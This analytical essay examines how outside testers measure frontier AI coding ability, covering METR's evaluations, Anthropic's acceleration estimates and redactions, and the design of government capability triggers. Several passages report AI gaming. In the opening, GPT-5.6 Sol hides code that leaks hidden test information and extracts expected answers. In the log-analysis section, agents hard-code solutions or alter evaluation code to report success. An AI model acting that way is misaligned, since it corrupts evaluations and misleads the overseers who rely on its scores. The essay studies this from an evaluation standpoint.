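In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

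The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

None of these treatments solves the problem. A model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting every cheating run as a failure can make the estimate too low. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

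The standard method is a reasonable way to report a score but not a cautious way to set an upper bound. A cautious tester would use the highest of the three figures, but that figure, more than 270 hours, is too high to rule anything out. METR did not consider any of the three robust, and it based its upper bound for this model mostly on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From this evidence, it concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research.

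OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the full chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex. More access of this type would not have shown how well the model would have performed without cheating. A tester could find out by closing the loopholes and running the affected tasks again. Rewording the harness's prompts and the task descriptions may also help, since METR thinks both influence how often a model cheats.

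### Reading the logs

METR could produce three estimates because it knew which runs involved cheating, which a list of passes and failures would not have shown. Kirgis and colleagues argue that every credible evaluation of agents needs log analysis, the systematic study of what an agent received, what it did and how the test graded the result. In the logs they collected, agents had looked up benchmark answers online, returned hard-coded solutions and changed the evaluation code to report success.

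Testers can also use logs to find scores that are too low because of what METR calls spurious failures. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by over 10%. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a scoring bug in HCAST, one of the task sets behind METR's time horizons, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

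Their own case study used the airline tasks of τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and measured the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made this figure almost 50% too low. Such a strict measure magnifies small faults. If a fault randomly spoils one attempt in ten, an agent that would otherwise always succeed will succeed in all five attempts only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

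How much checking a log analysis needs depends on its purpose. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases. To correct a coding score, the tester needs a reliable count of spurious failures and false successes across the whole test, so mistakes in both directions matter. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect but note that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations.

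An outside tester may also lack the complete log. The agent's instructions can come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. The chain of thought is especially useful because an agent's intention to cheat or underperform often appears there before it acts. Without it, a tester has to guess the agent's intention from its commands.

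### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest measurements of public models on 20 November 2026. They found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

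These numbers are close to Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this forecast was far too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was consistent with almost any view of the trend. The comparison with November is also approximate, because METR has changed its tasks.

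The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's time-horizon data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
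|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Take people's failed attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down |

If an error of the last kind applied to the 27-hour result, the true value could be from 12 to 62 hours. An error that affects all models equally does not change the doubling time, but it could easily change whether a model appears to have reached a trigger set at 40 hours. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

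The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the update alone is not good evidence that progress has sped up since then.

As models come close to solving every task in a set, choices in the analysis matter more because there are few failures to show where a model's limit is. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Cotra adds that METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate, rather than measure, how long they take humans.

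Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design. At the current pace, the best models' horizons would pass 32 hours within a few months.

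The new tasks also include some that a computer can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers found none of them clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues see improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

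These results suggest that high scores on checkable coding tasks overstate how well models can do research that depends on judgement. A government could include such research in its trigger, but experts would then have to rate the results, which is slower than running automatic tests and leaves more room for disagreement about whether a model has reached the threshold.

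## Testing from inside the company: METR's assessments of 2026

METR's own test results were becoming less certain for the newest models, so during 2026 it began to examine developers' evidence as well. In its most detailed look at a single company, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Its staff saw results for models that outsiders could not use, but they did not run those models in this project, so they did not reproduce the results.

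### From single models to whole companies

In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said it planned to assess each company as a whole periodically, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. These assessments don't depend on release dates, so they can cover a model that a company uses internally and never sells.

METR also began to check companies' arguments. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its model was used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

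The first assessment under the new approach was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It mainly examined whether AI agents inside a company could start running without human knowledge or permission, so METR had to find out how capable those agents were. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could publish, and then wrote the public report.

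The companies had no right to approve that public report, which was an improvement on the terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But each could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information. All four companies that METR names stayed to the end, though readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew.

METR openly describes how much it depended on the companies' goodwill. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it mentioned them only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it makes the report poorly suited to a coding trigger, because a government would need to know which company had reached the threshold.

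### What the internal models could do

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did so on work where progress is easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating what an opponent would do.

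METR based this on six benchmarks, four of them its own, on eight open-ended challenges, and on what the companies told it about their use of agents. In one of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. In the same month, METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The two statements are compatible because a time horizon is an average over a mix of tasks, whereas MirrorCode tests a type of work that suits agents especially well. METR also found that agents had cheated in some of the long runs that looked successful.

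These tests give a rare indication of how far ahead internal models were. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary, all four companies confirmed they had shared their best models. METR found that none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented model as of 19 May. If so, the lead was small, at least by that date.

However, 19 May was about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, which allowed time for more information to become public. A "publicly documented" model is also not necessarily "publicly available". Only selected partners could use Claude Mythos Preview at the time, so a tester who relied on models on general sale would still have been behind.

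METR says the companies provided models and information, but it does not mention private harnesses. The exercise therefore addressed one cause of the elicitation gap, the lack of access to newer models, and may not have addressed the others.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

By September METR was relying mainly on a developer's own measurements even for an ordinary pre-release evaluation. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's contribution to research. METR also had 10 business days to test the model, half the time the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It ran only a few tests, to complement Anthropic's information.

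The larger assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's effort took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Accounts of METR's access differ. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) writes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, which leaves open whether it had some access. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

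METR's own description supports Brinsa. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic offered access to "internal data", including training metrics, the computing power used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, forecasts for a future model, and staff interviews. The list doesn't include the internal models themselves or mention Anthropic's internal harness, so METR was inspecting Anthropic's measurements.

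Some of the confusion probably comes from a separate arrangement that began during the assessment. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that autumn, but that was for a separate pre-release evaluation.

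The table compares METR's assessments since late 2025.

| Assessment | Did METR run the newest model it assessed? | What else the company supplied | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Yes | Answers to a list of questions | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Yes, for four companies | Non-public information about capabilities, internal use and the pace of progress | Each company could redact its information or leave silently |
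| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Yes, over 10 business days | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version |
| Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | No | Internal metrics and scores, and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

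METR thus learned most about a developer's research in the one assessment where it did not test the newest models. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and a few weeks of testing the latest one would have added only one data point.

### Twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

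The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind puts models and benchmarks on one scale, using the same logistic function as the time-horizon curve:

expected score = σ( α × (C − D) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability grows. Fitting all the scores together gives each model a single value of C, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. The acceleration is then a ratio of two growth rates:

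acceleration = index points per year since October 2025 / index points per year before

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since the earlier period as they did during it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For example, if they had gained 10 points a year in the earlier period (an invented figure), they would have gained 19 points a year since. At that rate, Anthropic's progress in the last year would have taken nearly two years at the old pace.

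The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models in the fit. The result also depends on how the index spaces out difficult tasks. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than they are on the index, solving a few more of them is a larger advance. Under other assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

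When METR included all developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only the scores catching up, and 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Other companies' scores would then be a worse guide to real progress, and the Anthropic figure would deserve more weight.

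METR had internal scores from Anthropic for this assessment but presumably not from OpenAI or Google, so the figure of 1.4 probably combines one company's newest unreleased models with its competitors' public ones. If those competitors also have much stronger unreleased models, the ratio for the whole industry could be higher. The figure could equally be correct, and other developers may have accelerated less.

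Adding the newer internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9. These models continue along the steeper trend line, which makes it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then went back to its usual pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An outsider with only public scores could have come close to METR's number, but would have had much less reason to think that the faster pace was lasting. METR placed the unreleased models on the curve by the date each became available to most Anthropic employees, which outsiders usually don't learn for a model that never goes on sale.

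These findings concern only tasks with clear answers. METR did not establish that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast at choosing research directions or judging whether a result is interesting.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

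In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

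Cotra starts from the point that a model's overall capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, improvements in methods must come more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps two to three times as fast given the uncertainties. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

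progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't grow faster than before, researchers would have to become four to nine times as productive to make methods improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiment compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

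software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the researchers' effective labour, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress rises by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, for a total doubling. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of this increase and compute for 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration directly to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

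In Cotra's analysis, the AI makes researchers around 10 times as productive. If research compute instead grew in step with productivity, a gain of two or three times would be enough for the company to advance at the same speed. A government would probably want to respond differently to these two situations.

Tadepalli's argument depends on how easily Anthropic could get more research compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written digest of the post, Tadepalli concedes that the model assumes a constant cost for each additional unit of compute. If compute becomes more expensive as the company uses more, AI deserves more of the credit. The cost per unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute to bring AI's share back to 80%.

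Tadepalli's argument depends on research compute having grown faster than before, and data on spending don't show whether it has. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates fourfold yearly growth, but that figure includes spending on training and serving customers. Steady growth at that rate would also support steady progress, not necessarily faster progress.

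METR may have seen numbers relevant to this, since Anthropic gave it data on computing power. Its published statement rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but does not rule out research compute. People outside Anthropic and METR therefore cannot tell whether research compute was the cause.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

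METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Judging by the accounts of Cotra, Mowshowitz and Brinsa, readers are in roughly the following position:

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The AECI estimates, their intervals and the results of other analyses | A wide range of other evidence for the acceleration |
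| AI causes most of it | Staff comments, informal polls and METR's estimate of 80% | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration in the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of various bottlenecks |

Outsiders can only partly check even the first row. They can compare the released models' scores with independent ones, which usually agree to within a few points on coding benchmarks, but they can't rerun the unreleased models that make the acceleration look lasting.

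The missing evidence might not settle the disagreements. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. But other experts can't offer a better interpretation without seeing it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

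This defence has some merit. A description of exactly how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would help any company that wants the same result, and publishing it could worsen the problem that a coding trigger is meant to warn of. But this justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors, not from governments. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the full report and should subpoena Anthropic.

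Now that leading companies have committed to letting evaluators in, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. The distinction in its title applies to METR's assessments. METR had access, but most of the evidence stayed inside the company, so readers have little to test its conclusion against and must mostly take METR's word for it.

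Six weeks before METR published the assessment, Cotra (2026) made a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warning that safety standards can't develop if they rest on opaque judgement. An auditor normally checks a company's accounts against settled rules. AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify this way, and researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Outside experts therefore need to see the evidence to work out what the rules should be.

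Coding is easier to assess because testers can at least agree on what it means for a program to pass its tests. An evaluator could publish an internal model's score, along with the tasks, harness settings and token budget, without explaining how the company trained the model. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, also emphasises repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise alongside access.

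### Seeing the best results without reproducing them

An evaluator inside the company can use its records to learn about both parts of the elicitation gap, the newer models and the better use of shared ones. METR saw scores for models that no one else outside Anthropic could test, and it could interpret the scores Anthropic produced with its own harness without guessing how good that harness was. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. The case for that judgment would have been much weaker with public benchmark scores alone.

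But recorded scores are only as reliable as the tests that produced them. Anthropic itself found the bug that had shortened its models' context windows, but an evaluator who saw only the resulting scores could easily have missed it. A final score can also hide cheating. METR knew how much cheating affected GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon only because it had read the runs.

A company's records also contain only results from tests the company chose to run. If nobody at Anthropic has tried a particular harness on a new model, there is no score to inspect. The highest recorded score is therefore a lower limit on what the developer could achieve.

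A more immediate weakness is that the assessment provides a good deal of information about Anthropic but very little about whether OpenAI, Google, Meta or a Chinese developer is accelerating. METR tentatively plans another assessment of several companies in late 2026, and OpenAI has signed agreements with its own assessors. Staffing need not be the main obstacle to wider coverage. This assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, so examining five developers twice a year at the same depth would take around 275 person-weeks, or between five and six full-time staff. Permission is harder to get than staff, and under the current voluntary arrangements a company that has reached a trigger could refuse it.

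The employee-like access that METR received in October could make reproduction possible, if it extends to unreleased models and the internal harness. METR could choose ten long coding tasks that Anthropic had not seen, rather than repeat all of the company's tests. It could run the ten tasks with Anthropic's newest model and best tools, and read the logs. Five attempts at each task, with the thorough budget described earlier, would cost about $10,800 in total at public prices. If the scores differed greatly from those Anthropic had reported on similar work, METR would have reason to investigate further.

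## How a gap delays a coding trigger, and trigger designs that allow for it

If outside testers underestimate a model's coding ability, they notice late that it has reached a coding trigger. The delay depends on the size of the error and how fast models are improving. At the current pace, the differences found on ordinary coding benchmarks would delay detection by between three weeks and four months, and the time needed for access, testing and reporting can double that. In the closest real case so far, though, the dispute was over how to interpret a company's internal data, which better testing would not have settled.

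### From a low measurement to a late alarm

Suppose the best model's time horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months. After t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

A tester who measures it too low by a factor f sees only H(t)/f. The true horizon reaches a trigger of T hours when H(t) = T, but the tester's figure reaches T only when H(t) = f × T. Growing by a factor of f takes log₂ f doublings, so

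delay = d × log₂ f

Getting the model, testing it and reporting the result take another L months. The total delay is then d × log₂ f + L, and by the time the government hears the result, the true horizon is f × 2^(L/d) times the trigger.

The table uses the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026 and the slower, long-run doubling time of seven months that Kwa and colleagues found in early 2025. The last two columns assume a three-month lag.

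| Horizon measured too low by a factor of | Delay from the error, d = 3.6 | Delay from the error, d = 7 | True horizon when the report arrives, d = 3.6 | True horizon when the report arrives, d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 0 | 0 | 1.8 × trigger | 1.3 × trigger |
| 1.5 | 2.1 months | 4.1 months | 2.7 × trigger | 2.0 × trigger |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months | 3.6 × trigger | 2.7 × trigger |
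| 4 | 7.2 months | 14 months | 7.1 × trigger | 5.4 × trigger |

When models improve faster, a measurement error delays the trigger less, because the tester's figure reaches the trigger level sooner. But the three-month reporting lag matters more, because models improve more before the report arrives. So the faster models improve, the more a government gains from quick reporting compared with better elicitation.

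### What the known gaps are worth in months

Developers and testers usually report scores, not time horizons. The time-horizon curve gives a rough conversion:

log₂ f = [logit(developer's score) − logit(tester's score)] / β

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). With a steepness of β = 0.6, the invented value used earlier, four of the gaps from previous sections convert as follows.

| Comparison | Developer's score | Tester's score | f | Delay at d = 3.6 |
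|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Pro, tester uses Codex | 57.7 | 54.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 months |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1, tester uses Codex | 88.0 | 83.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 months |
| Tester has Claude Fable 5, developer has Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 44.4 | 33.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 months |
| GPT-5.4 mini, SWE-bench Pro, tester uses a simple harness | 54.4 | 38.3 | 2.1 | 3.9 months |

A one-point gap corresponds to more months near the top of a benchmark than in the middle. The GPT-5.5 gap is only about one and a half times the GPT-5.4 gap in points, but three times as large in months. These figures are rough and probably low. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, scores rise less with the time horizon than they do on this curve, so the same difference in score can correspond to a larger f.

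A private harness could matter more. Taken literally, the Opus 4.6 kernel result is a gap of more than a factor of five in human working time, which corresponds to a delay of more than eight months. But the result comes from one task and the best of many runs.

When a tester has only the older model, the delay can also be measured in calendar time, from the developer's first internal use of the new model to the tester's access to it. The formula can include either that time, as part of L, or the score difference, as f, but including both would count the same shortfall twice.

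### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the best available horizon grows smoothly, but it jumps each time a new best model appears. Suppose that happens every three months, each new model has 1.8 times its predecessor's horizon, and testers underestimate horizons by a factor of 1.5. About 70% of the time, they will miss the first model past the trigger and have to wait three months for the next one. The other 30% of the time there is no delay, so the average is still 2.1 months.

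The doubling time may also change. Cotra thinks AI could speed up research more and more as it improves. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, models would improve 3.2-fold during a three-month lag.

Testers also have no constant value of f to look up. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours or 71 hours, depending only on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. If the higher figure were right, a tester who reported the lower one would set off the alarm 9.5 months late. Undetected cheating pushes f below 1, which makes its logarithm negative and sets off the alarm early.

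Some triggers, including part of Anthropic's threshold for AI research, are based on the pace of progress. If testers always measure horizons at half their true length, they will still calculate the correct doubling time, because the error cancels out. But a change in the error would mislead them. Suppose the true horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, and over one year the testers improve their harness enough to remove a twofold error. They will count 4.3 doublings and report that progress has sped up by 30% when the pace hasn't changed.

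### The August 2026 Risk Report

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July describes two ways its models could reach the threshold. They could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or Anthropic could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of capability progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling.

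Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) by 9, a year of doubled progress multiplies it by 81.

In August Anthropic published a Risk Report on the models it had in July. An outsider with only public models couldn't have tested all of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one internal model seemed more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. METR read a private version of the report, and Brinsa gives the figures from both versions.

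| | Anthropic's public report | Anthropic's private report | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low | One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97 |
| Past the factor of 2? | Not yet | "Plausible" | Plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold |

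METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it objected to the public wording. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's case against Anthropic's wording is stronger than the case for it, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores, for example, had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. "Not yet" accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, since its central estimate was below two and it thought the true figure was probably lower still. But the public version left out the company's view that it might have passed two.

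This dispute was about how to interpret internal data. A weak harness did not cause it, because METR was working from Anthropic's own figures, which already reflected the company's models and tools. A trigger can therefore fail to give a clear alarm even when the reviewer has seen the developer's numbers.

#### Two ambiguities in the threshold

Brinsa quotes the public report as saying that AI was not yet making research twice as fast. The policy's threshold, however, depends on whether progress as a whole has doubled in speed and whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. That threshold could be met even if AI alone has not doubled the speed. For example, if progress is 2.2 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI's own contribution is a factor of 2.2^0.8, or about 1.9.

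The baseline matters just as much. The policy compares the current pace with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it saw, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed significantly. METR's main comparison was with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that a slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. In an invented example, if models gained 10 points a year in METR's baseline period, 12 in the fastest earlier period and 19 now, the current pace is 1.9 times the first and about 1.6 times the second.

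Anthropic has changed this part of the text before. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could take this to mean doubling either progress or researcher productivity, and that version 3.1 made clear it meant progress. The clarification was reasonable, but it shows that a company that writes its own threshold can also change it as its models get close to it.

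#### What happened next

Estimates of the speed-up kept rising. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more in late September, and later estimates were 1.7 and 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

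METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, the date the review refers to. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons roughly double in that period. Even with no elicitation error, the public learned of METR's doubts about one generation of models when the next was probably in use.

The policy would not necessarily have required METR's review. It requires external review when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the research threshold. The company's trust can also request a review. A company that decides its model is just short of the threshold therefore avoids automatic external review of that decision.

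### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for AI research too. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | None for AI research | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
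| Higher threshold | Can replace all research staff, or progress doubles | A superhuman research agent, or a model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Google DeepMind's own governance bodies |
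| Elicitation | The policy does not fix the tests or harness in advance | The best available harness, and a version of the model that rarely refuses | A harness meant to approximate what people will build with the model |

Each company decides for itself whether it has reached its thresholds. None of the thresholds is a coding score. Most depend on what happens inside the company, such as how much researchers gain from an assistant or how fast the next model arrives, and a coding score is only a proxy for these. An outside tester with perfect elicitation could measure the model's coding ability and still not know whether the company's research had sped up.

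Anthropic once had something closer to a coding trigger. In 2024 it tested autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, a range the best public models have since surpassed. Its policy later included a threshold for fully automating entry-level research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold when it rewrote the policy that month. The current policy says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

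### Trigger designs

A government could set its own trigger instead of adopting a company's. Five trigger designs allow for the elicitation gap, and they can be combined.

#### A lower threshold with a safety margin

The government can leave the gap as it is and set the alarm low enough to make up for it:

alarm level = T / (f × 2^(L/d))

If the government wants to know before any model has a 40-hour horizon, and assumes a twofold error and a three-month lag, the alarm level at d = 3.6 is 40 / 3.56, or about 11 hours. This design is the easiest to start with because the government needs no cooperation from the developer beyond ordinary access to its models.

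It only works if f is about right. The alarm comes about three months early if the true error is 1.1 instead of 2, and 3.6 months late if it is 4. A developer that wanted a weaker trigger could argue for a small f, and outsiders would struggle to refute it because the evidence is private.

An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests that left a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model. The company later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead.

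Three months of unnecessary precautions may be a small burden if they consist of extra reporting, but a very large one if they include a halt to training. The three-month figure also assumes that progress continues. If progress stalled just above the alarm level, the false alarm could last for years. A modest first response, such as closer testing, makes a wide margin much easier to justify.

#### The developer's own harness

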